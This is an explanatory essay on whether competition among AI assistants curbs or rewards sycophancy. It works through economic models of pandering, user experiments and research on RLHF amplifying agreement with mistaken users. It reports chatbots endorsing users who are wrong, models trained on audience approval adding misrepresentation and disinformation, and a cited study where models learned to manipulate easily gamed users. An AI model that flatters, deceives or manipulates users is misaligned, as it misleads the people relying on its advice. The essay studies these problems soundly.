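Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply the same idea to news outlets. An outlet that wants a reputation for quality slants its reports toward what its audience already believes, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. They predict less slant where the audience gets independent evidence about what happened.

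The patient's case shows why. Suppose she sometimes learns which recommendation was right before she decides whether to keep her assistant. A wrong recommendation proves that the assistant is mediocre, and a right one raises the chance that it is excellent to 59%. When the mediocre assistant's analysis points to exercise, recommending treatment rather than exercise raises its reputation by about 6 percentage points if she doesn't learn the truth in time. If she does, recommending treatment lowers its reputation by about 13 points on average, because exercise is more likely to be right. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium if she learns the truth before deciding in at least 32% of cases.

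Rivals can supply some of that feedback. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. If each independent rival has a 15% chance of revealing the truth before the patient judges her assistant, the chance that at least one does so is 28% with two rivals and 39% with three, which is the number she needs in this example.

Competition can expose bad advice only if the rivals are independent, however. An owner of two news outlets has little reason to let one expose the other. Rival AI assistants belong to different companies, but they often make the same mistakes. If a user checked her assistant's answer with a rival that had the same gap in its knowledge, the rival would confirm the error and make her assistant look reliable.

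### When people enjoy hearing that they are right

Gentzkow and Shapiro's audience wants accurate news and mistakes agreement for accuracy. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from readers who simply prefer news that fits their beliefs. These readers also dislike slant, so an outlet has to trade one off against the other. In the model, a reader's dissatisfaction rises with the square of the distance between the report and the evidence, and with the square of the distance between the report and her belief. If c is the weight she puts on the first and k the weight she puts on the second, the report she likes best is

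(c × evidence + k × belief) / (c + k)

If the evidence points to 20 sessions, a patient believes she needs 10, and she values accuracy and agreement with her belief equally, she is happiest with an assistant that tells her 15. A monopolist says 15 because it can then charge her the most. If a second company enters the market, both say 15, since one that said 20 would lose her to the other. They undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so she pays less for the same slanted advice.

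Readers who want only information (k = 0) get unslanted news even from a monopolist, and for them too, competition only lowers the price. Readers' preferences determine the slant in both cases.

Competition has a different effect when readers disagree with one another. Suppose patients need 20 sessions on average, but their beliefs range evenly from 10 to 30. A monopolist serving all of them slants its reports toward 20. Mullainathan and Shleifer show that two competing companies split the market and slant toward points 1.5 times as far from the middle as the most extreme customers, which are 5 and 35 in this example. If the evidence in one case points to 24 sessions, the monopolist reports 22, while the competitors report 14.5 and 29.5, so both are less accurate than the monopolist.

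The companies go to such extremes to avoid a price war. A company that moved toward the middle would win some customers from its rival, but their products would then be more alike and both companies would have to charge less. If assistants are free or all cost the same, the companies no longer have this reason to stay at the extremes, and each would gain users by moving toward the middle.

A patient who consults both companies can do better than the monopolist's customers. In the model, outlets slant only by leaving facts out. The company that reports 14.5 has omitted facts in favor of treatment, and the one that reports 29.5 has omitted facts against it. She can recover all the evidence and arrive at 24 by combining the facts from both. Averaging their conclusions would give her 22, which is still wrong. If both companies slanted the same way, the more slanted one would add nothing to what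 the less slanted one told her.

Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety among readers improves accuracy more than competition does. An earlier paper by Gentzkow and Shapiro had found many false beliefs among viewers of the Arab broadcaster al-Jazeera. Mullainathan and Shleifer read that paper as favoring more Western news in the region, and they object that the new channels would mostly attract people who already sympathized with them and that al-Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme.

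A varied audience can be less of an advantage with AI assistants than with newspapers, because an assistant can adapt its answer to each user. A newspaper has to print one story for everybody, so papers with different readers leave out different facts. Two assistants that flatter the same user will tend to leave out the same facts. Each user is then like an audience whose members all share the same beliefs, and for that kind of audience competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant.

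### Choosing between two chatbots' answers

Hörner and Onuchic's model is closer to the way companies train and compare chatbots. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one, and the company uses these choices to adjust a chatbot or decide which one to release. One chatbot has the source or tool it needs to answer, while the other can only guess. Both aim only to be picked, not to mislead the person. She wants to pick the informed one but has only a rough idea of the answer.

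The model puts the state on a scale from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. For the patient, this range corresponds to 0 to 40 sessions. In this example, her own estimate is off by at most 0.5, or 10 sessions, with every error within that range equally likely. She can therefore rule out any answer more than 10 sessions from her estimate. The informed chatbot always passes this check if it tells the truth, so when only one answer passes, she knows which to pick. When both pass, she has to break the tie.

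A guess of 20 passes her check half the time, because the middle of the scale is close to many possible estimates. A guess of 40 passes only a quarter of the time. If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, the guessing chatbot does best by saying 20 whatever the question, and she picks it 25% of the time.

To stop this drift to the middle, she can favor the guess further from 20 when there is a tie. The table shows how often each guess would have to win its ties for all guesses to do equally well.

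| Guess, in sessions | Passes her check | Chosen if she tosses a coin | Ties it must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 or 30 | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 5 or 35 | 36% | 18% | 58% |
| 0 or 40 | 25% | 13% | 83% |

With the ties in the last column, she picks the guessing chatbot 20.8% of the time whatever it says. One way to do this is to base her choice only on the more extreme of the two answers. If that answer is close to 20, she picks it about half the time. She picks it 63% of the time if it is 10 sessions away from 20, and 83% of the time if it is at the end of the scale.

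In equilibrium the guesser spreads its guesses evenly over the scale, just as the true answers are spread. As a result, when both answers pass, each is equally likely to have come from the informed chatbot, and she can break the tie however she likes. The rule therefore never requires her to pick an answer she finds less credible.

Under this rule, the informed chatbot does better by being honest than by exaggerating, because only a false answer can fail her check. When the right number is 20, an honest answer gets it picked 71% of the time, even though it loses most ties. If it claimed 30 instead, it would fail her check half the time.

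She picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time overall, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that she can't do better by committing to another rule or staging a more elaborate debate. If her own error is below five sessions, she does worse when the second chatbot sees the first's answer before giving its own. Babbling is also an equilibrium, as in other cheap-talk models.

The crucial difference from Ottaviani and Sørensen's setting is that she chooses between the chatbots. If their rewards instead depended directly on how likely she thought each was to be informed, two equally plausible answers would have to earn the same reward, as in the coin toss, and the chatbots would pander again.

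Some pandering returns when Hörner and Onuchic relax their assumptions. The guessing chatbot may stop giving extreme answers if they are rarely right. It also avoids them if it starts with the better reputation, so it stays closer to what users expect to hear. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 60% chance that the more trusted chatbot is the informed one. If that chatbot is guessing, it only gives answers between about 7 and 33 sessions, while a less trusted guesser uses the whole scale. At 75%, the range shrinks to between 13 and 27. The informed chatbot still tells the truth in all these variants.

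That last result depends on one chatbot knowing everything relevant that the other knows. Hörner and Onuchic allow both to be imperfectly informed, but they assume that the weaker one's information is a noisier version of the stronger one's. If each has independent evidence, the argument for truth-telling no longer applies. This is probably often the case for commercial rivals that search different sources.

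### Would real evaluators favor the less expected answer?

This equilibrium depends on how people break ties. If the patient always broke ties in favor of the answer nearer the middle, a chatbot that said 20 every time would win whenever it passed her check, which is half the time. She would then pick the guesser as often as the informed chatbot, so reading the answers would not help her choose between them.

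No study that Hörner and Onuchic cite directly tests their tie-breaking rule, but the evidence on how people choose between sources suggests the opposite. They cite an experiment by Michael Thaler in which people judged news that suited their politics more likely to come from a truthful source, and research on chatbots in which human raters favored responses that agreed with the user.

The closest test, *The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020), studied how people choose between an expert and a populist, meaning an adviser that repeats commonly held beliefs even when they are wrong. Participants could earn money by choosing the more accurate of the two. According to *`Identify the Expert'*, a description of the design, the researchers first put economic questions to academic economists in Europe and the United States and kept the questions on which at least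 70% agreed. Members of the public in England and Wales then gave their own answers and saw the answers of two computerized advisers, one of which always gave the economists' answer.

In a later version, Alysandratos and colleagues report that people chose the populist even when they knew exactly how both advisers worked. Correct reasoning can't explain this, since people still chose the populist in a case where the available information should have let them identify the expert every time. Overconfidence in their own answers explains only part of their choice.

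The participants had good reason to prefer the expert and still chose the adviser that sounded right, so they seem unlikely to favor the less expected answer when they have no reason to prefer either adviser. But the experiment covers economic policy, where laypeople hold firm views that economists reject. People may be less attached to their guesses about a software error or a train timetable.

Evaluators also seem to like familiar wording. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research finding that the human ratings used to train models favor familiar text, and that AI models acting as judges similarly favor predictable text. These preferences concern style more than substance, and a plainly worded answer can still be surprising. Rewarding all unusual answers would not help, because making a model's text more random adds more incoherence than novelty, according to evidence cited in the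 same paper. Hörner and Onuchic's rule favors an extreme answer only after it has passed a check, without which an evaluator would be rewarding nonsense.

### Getting advisers to admit their biases

Competing to be chosen may also make advisers more open about what they want. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) studies advisers who care about the user's decision, when the user doesn't know how biased each one is. Before learning anything about her case, each adviser says whether its bias is small or large. She then hires one, which learns the facts of her case and advises her through ordinary cheap talk.

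A lone adviser never reveals its bias in an equilibrium where its later advice is at all useful. An adviser with a large bias wants to appear to have a small one, because the user then discounts its high reports less. The user could try to reward an adviser for admitting a large bias by paying attention to finer distinctions in its advice. But any reward big enough to make the more biased adviser honest would also tempt the less biased one to claim a large bias.

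With two advisers, the patient can also reward honesty about bias through her choice of whom to hire. In one example, each adviser's bias is either about 6.7 or 8 sessions on the patient's scale. If both announce the same bias, she hires one at random and listens to its advice. If the announcements differ, she hires the one that announced the smaller bias but ignores what it says about her back. Suppose an adviser with the larger bias claims to have the smaller one. If its rival admits to the larger bias, the adviser that lied is hired but ignored, whereas telling the truth would have given it an even chance of being heard.

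Honesty about bias is an equilibrium here if between 61% and 81% of advisers have the larger bias. If the share is lower, the more biased advisers do better by lying. If it is higher, the less biased advisers do better by claiming the larger bias, because they are then more likely to match their rival's announcement and be heard.

The patient loses a lot of information this way. If 70% of advisers have the larger bias, the two announcements differ in 42% of cases, and each time she learns nothing about how many sessions she needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find an example in which she still ends up better off than she could be without the announcements. But when the announcements differ, she has to hire according to a public random draw that picks the *more* biased adviser 65% of the time. Going unhired must also be much worse for a more biased adviser than for a less biased one. Users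 of AI assistants seem unlikely to follow such a rule. The example shows that competition can reveal a bias that a lone adviser would hide, but not that ordinary competition for customers will do so.

### What separates the honest outcome from the flattering one

These models disagree about competition largely because they make different assumptions about the user. Three of those assumptions do most of the work.

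1. **Whether she wants accuracy.** If she does, an adviser panders only because agreement looks like competence, and better information about its record can cure that. If she enjoys agreement for its own sake, she may know perfectly well that her assistant slants its answers and still prefer it to an accurate rival. The same person can be both kinds of user, for instance when she wants the right dose of a medicine but also wants to hear that she was right in a quarrel.

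2. **Whether she can check.** In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a patient whose own estimate may be off by 20 sessions picks the informed chatbot 67% of the time. The figure is 79% if her error is at most 10 sessions and 95% if it is at most two. The people who most need advice are therefore the worst at choosing an adviser, although the two answers still reduce their uncertainty by more, because they had more of it to begin with. Hörner and Onuchic cite a survey by Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat in which people had to tell true news stories from false ones. Differences in social and economic background mattered up to ten times as much as whether a story suited the reader's politics.

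3. **When feedback arrives.** The truth disciplines an adviser only if it comes out before the user decides whom to keep. A programmer learns within seconds that the code an assistant wrote doesn't run. The back-pain patient may wait months to find out how she feels after treatment, and will have renewed her subscription several times by then. If she rates the answer, she will probably do so within a minute of reading it, when all she can judge is whether it sounds right.

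Even quick feedback works only if people act on it. The Irish Times' *Stocktake* column reports that in the 2020 version of Alysandratos and colleagues' experiment, almost half the participants still chose the charlatan after seeing the correct answer 11 times.

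## Do users reward assistants that flatter them?

Competition gives companies a reason to make their assistants more candid if users abandon assistants that flatter them, but more flattering if users keep returning to those assistants. Recent experiments seem to support both possibilities. People who talked about their personal problems preferred a chatbot that took their side, but people making economic decisions slightly preferred the less flattering of two chatbots.

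### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some press coverage treats this as a relative difference. For example, Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view.

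The 49% gap is in percentage points, as the counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same name show. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, along with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists. When these human respondents took a clear position, they endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. The models' average was 87%. A rate 49% higher than the human one would have been only 58%.

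According to Stanford University (2026), the 49% figure also covers posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Because a relative increase from zero is undefined, the 49% figure makes sense for both sets of requests only as a difference in percentage points.

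The 39% and 87% leave out the majority of replies, which took no clear position. The preprint's counts also give the shares of all replies to the requests for personal advice.

| | Clearly endorsed | Clearly objected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| The 11 models combined | 25% | 3% | 72% |

By this count, the models endorsed users about twice as often as people did but objected about a sixth as often. Someone who takes a bad plan to one of these models is therefore more likely to miss out on an objection than to hear open praise.

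The models objected more often to harmful conduct. In a third set of statements, which described actions such as lying or forging a signature, they still endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a position. The rate ranged from 22% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 71% for DeepSeek's. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Personal problems

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how people respond to flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, but both were polite.

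People who talked to the approving version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the assistant's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read a single reply. The approving reply again did better. When the researchers attributed it to an AI system rather than a person, people trusted the source less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

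These results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer flattery to honest advice. The disapproving version condemned users whatever they had done, even though the researchers had asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

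Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, removed validating language from a model's answers by passing them through a second model. In one study, 500 people described a personal situation and talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

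Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

The preference also lasted. Another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

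However, people were no more likely to drop out of the study if they had one of the less flattering chatbots. This is weak evidence about customer loyalty, since participants earned a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions.

### Economic decisions

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann study a very different kind of advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that economists commonly study. In one, a participant received $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger. The amount she sent would double, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost. Other tasks included investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding whether to lease a more fuel-efficient car.

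Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or after talking for a few minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was meant to resemble ChatGPT, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers told the other chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%.

The more flattering chatbot did slightly worse on every measure of approval. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers acted on this last answer for one participant in 100, so it had some consequence.

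Conlon and Schwardmann also varied which model ran the chatbot. People rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were five to six points more likely to choose it again. A company would therefore have gained several times as much approval by offering the newer model as by toning down the flattery.

### Learning from an assistant that flatters

People still learned from the chatbot despite its flattery. Without a chatbot, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, their choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate. Yet 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a flattering chatbot would drive choices further apart.

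Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect flattery and correct for it. Suppose two patients with the same back problem both need 20 sessions, but one believes she needs 10 and the other believes she needs 30. A flattering assistant shifts its answer four sessions toward each patient's belief, telling the first 16 and the second 24. If both patients know it does this, they undo the shift and arrive at 20.

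Now suppose the company increases the shift to seven sessions and the patients don't notice. The assistant says 13 and 27, they still correct by four, and they end up at 17 and 23. They are much closer together than when they started, but further apart than with the smaller shift. This fits the result for the more flattering chatbot, which did not bring participants' choices significantly closer together or push them apart. A patient who doesn't correct the answer also learns less than one who does. In the experiment, people who used AI less than once a week moved less toward those who leaned the other way.

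The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers did not measure how much flattery each person expected. Regular users might have moved further simply because they think more highly of AI advice, and they did rate the conversations as more useful. Correction would also be impossible if the assistant repeated "10" to one patient and "30" to the other, because neither could work out the 20, even if she knew how the assistant tends to answer.

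Longer conversations may also be more dangerous. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can be misled. The user shares a hunch and the assistant affirms it, so she becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, which it affirms too. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had at most four minutes to discuss a decision that the researchers had already defined, which left little room for this to happen.

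### Why the studies disagree

The three main tests of what users prefer differ in topic and in what they compared the flattering chatbot with.

| Study | Topic | Compared with | Result for the flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A real conflict in the user's life | A chatbot that always disapproved | 13% more willingness to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | Chosen by 54.6% |
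| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Economic decisions | A chatbot that already flattered | Chosen again 1.5 points less often |

The studies made different comparisons, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people prefer a supportive chatbot to a cold or hostile one, while Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people find a fawning one tiresome. Both can be true of the same person, so the results don't conflict.

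The choice of comparison chatbot also matters when measuring flattery's effects on judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, after a single conversation, people who had used a flattering chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than people who had used a neutral one. In their three-week study, users of the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues attribute to flattery may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

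The pattern is similar in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models made explicitly flattering or disagreeable sometimes did.

Topic probably matters too. Someone describing a quarrel may want comfort as much as advice, whereas someone estimating a tax bill gains little from hearing that her guess is good. The important difference may be whether the problem is the user's own, rather than whether it is a moral one. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks included moral choices, such as how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser, and the ordinary chatbot brought people together about as much on these as on the other tasks. But no participant had to defend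 how she had treated a friend or relative in real life.

The studies also measured different outcomes, and users can like an assistant that doesn't improve their decisions. Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt and whether they intended to apologize. Neither measure shows that a decision was wrong, because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann could check answers in some tasks, but those tasks are very different from the personal problems where people seem to enjoy flattery most.

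None of these studies measured whether customers kept or canceled a service. Cheng and colleagues' 13% figure is based on intentions stated after one conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose a chatbot for one more short task. Habit, price and the quality of the model could easily outweigh effects of this size.

### Where rivals would settle

Users may like a moderate amount of flattery, as they do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, which would reconcile these results. The patient who needed 20 sessions but believed she needed 10 was happiest with an assistant that said 15. If she had cared three times as much about agreement as about accuracy, she would have been happiest with one that said 12.5.

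Competing companies settle on the number she likes best. An assistant that said 11 or 20 would lose her, so competition leads neither to ever more flattery nor to neutral advice. On this view, Cheng and colleagues' argument that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that market forces are not making it worse.

Conlon and Schwardmann's audit of existing models is consistent with this. They sent 102 other models from 17 companies the opening message for each of the 30 tasks, once for each leaning. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters favored the user's leaning less than the experiment's chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT did, and none favored it as much as the experiment's more flattering chatbot. A few of the earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic, but there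 has been no significant trend since 2024. The audit includes models used in leading products in September 2026.

The experiments don't show exactly how much flattery users prefer, because none offered the same users a full range of levels on the same topic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested no neutral chatbot, so their participants might have liked one even better than the ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one level of flattery in each experiment, so their participants might have enjoyed more flattery.

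The steady level across companies could also come from similar training. Developers often train their models on people's ratings of answers, so the models might flatter to a similar degree even if customers didn't care. The audit also covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions. An assistant can become more flattering about quarrels while its answers to those questions stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.

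Users also differ in how much flattery they want. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 45% of people picked the neutral or the challenging chatbot, so a company could win customers by offering a more candid assistant. That would help users who want candor, but the majority, who prefer flattery, would still get it. An assistant that adjusts to each person could serve both groups without making anyone hear more criticism than they like.

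### Do users notice?

Some users clearly reward flattery, but others complain about it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Users complained about answers that opened with extravagant praise for ordinary questions. Some tested the assistant by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, and one found that it endorsed them all. Others noticed that it reversed its position when they reworded a question.

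Some users also compared rival assistants and reported that Claude or Gemini criticized work that ChatGPT had praised. Competition makes this kind of check possible, and these reports show that assistants can differ on a particular request even if they all favor the user on average. But when two assistants both praise a user's work, the user can't tell whether the work is good or both assistants are flattering them.

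Asking one assistant the same question from both sides can reveal more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree both times. Conlon and Schwardmann's audit used the same method, with a pair of opposite leanings for each task.

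The Reddit posts can't show how common such checks are, because Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for discussions of flattery and related topics. Experiments with ordinary users are less encouraging. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that Rathje and colleagues' participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote about their conversations, 7% of those who used the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the disapproving one.

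People can notice that an assistant agrees with them without seeing this as bias, because someone who thinks she is right expects a fair judge to agree. This makes the flattery harder to discount. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the approving reply had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was more objective.

Users may find open praise easier to recognize than quiet agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang on attitudes toward self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust. Noshin and colleagues cite research in which agreement reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. If this holds more widely, a company could please users by dropping the compliments and keeping the agreement. Users would complain less, but the advice would be no more accurate.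 In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments for and against the option a user leaned toward predicted the user's decision better than the chatbot's tone did.

Users who notice flattery don't necessarily leave. Noshin and colleagues found that some people asked ChatGPT to adopt a more critical persona or reworded their requests to get franker answers. They also cite an earlier study in which some users relied less on AI after noticing flattery. Rewording requests may improve the advice, but the company keeps the customer and loses nothing by flattering everyone else.

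Other users recognize the flattery and want it. Some of the Reddit users who were isolated or coping with trauma said they sought affirming answers for emotional support. A more candid rival would have little to offer them, and telling them that their assistant flatters them would not change their choice.

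## Does competing for approval make AI advisers less truthful?

Users' taste for flattery reaches an assistant mainly through training. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores new answers. They then adjust the assistant so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes an assistant agree more often with users who are wrong. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method.)

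Suppose the back-pain patient wrongly believes that she needs 40 sessions. The assistant can agree with her or correct her, and people who compare the two replies prefer agreement 55% of the time. The standard reward model chooses the gap r between the two replies' scores so that

chance of preferring agreement = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

Here r is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the company optimizes for the score. The table shows how often an assistant that agreed with 30% of such patients before training would agree with them afterward.

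| Optimization strength β | Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Raters prefer correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant, whether they favor agreement or correction. An answer that agrees with the user can win most comparisons against corrections and still score lower than the corrections do on average. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing answer 60–40 to each of nine ordinary corrections, but almost always prefer a tenth, excellent correction to it. The reward model then scores corrections higher on average.

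Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

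They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because she may share the mistake. They did not test this, but people who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for the bias in people's actual choices. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they had a model grade how agreeable the winning and losing answers were in three collections of comparisons. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of pairs, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. Some of that gap is harmless, because a good adviser agrees with users who are right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap grew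 to 23 percentage points.

In the Community Alignment collection, which sampled annotators from five countries, the gap on such claims was −2 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The collections differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove the conjecture about who rates. But it shows that a company can influence how much flattery it trains into a model by choosing whose votes to use.

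### Competing for a place in the rankings

Chatbot Arena also turns its votes into a public ranking of models, which gives companies a reason to please its voters. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model optimized for conversation. That version reached second place, but Meta released a different one to the public, which later ranked far lower. The site's operators changed their rules in response.

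They had already found that voters favor long answers with many headings, lists and bold text. Their correction estimates how much length and formatting add to a model's chance of winning and removes that advantage from its score. Correcting for flattery would be harder. A program can count headings, but it can't distinguish flattery from deserved agreement without knowing whether the voter was right.

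This is a fairly clear effect of competition, since a monopolist has no rival to outrank. But the reward for flattery seems modest. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time, and some of those wins were deserved. Still, these voters tend to go against the rule in Hörner and Onuchic's model, which keeps chatbots honest by favoring the less expected of two plausible answers.

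### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them in the role of 20 different people. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

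GPT-4o then checked new texts for problems. The table shows the percentage of texts it flagged before training and after the second form of training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
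| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most started low. After training, Qwen misrepresented the product in about four more pitches across the 1,024 test products. Even that increase is uncertain, because the results of three runs of the check overlapped, at 0.68 to 1.07% before training and 0.98 to 1.46% after. The trained Qwen also didn't sell noticeably more, winning 50.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, while the trained Llama won 55.9%.

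Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell to 5.53% with this training and 6.64% with the other, and the audience liked the new posts slightly better. So winning approval doesn't always require making things up.

The paper's abstract gives a starker impression because it reports relative changes and combines results from different experiments. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama trained on choices alone, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained on comments as well. Training on choices alone increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Its election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

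The labels can also be misleading. A text counts as "disinformation" if it contains numbers missing from its source, such as 80 deaths in a bombing where the article reported at least 78. A text counts as populist if it uses charged phrases such as "take back", which don't have to involve anything false.

The results also depended on how the simulated people were described. El and Zou first used short biographies, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They then repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

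Thirty-eight real people compared pitches Llama wrote for 49 products before training with those it wrote after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, which overstates the certainty because each person made about 24 of them.

The test shows that a simulated audience can predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that people like false ones. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been deceptive, too few to affect the result.

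The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch an invented feature. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish it. Language models may also be especially easy to sway with praise. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that adding a lot of praise to a tool's description made an AI agent about 43 percentage points more likely to pick it, an effect at least as large as that of adding a specification the agent could verify.

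A sales pitch also differs from advice because everyone knows that its writer wants a sale, and El and Zou's models had no repeat customers to lose. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) comes closer to advice, since it trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom wanted advice about what to do. It found that a model may learn to manipulate users whose feedback is easy to game, even if they are a very small fraction of all users. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily miss this.

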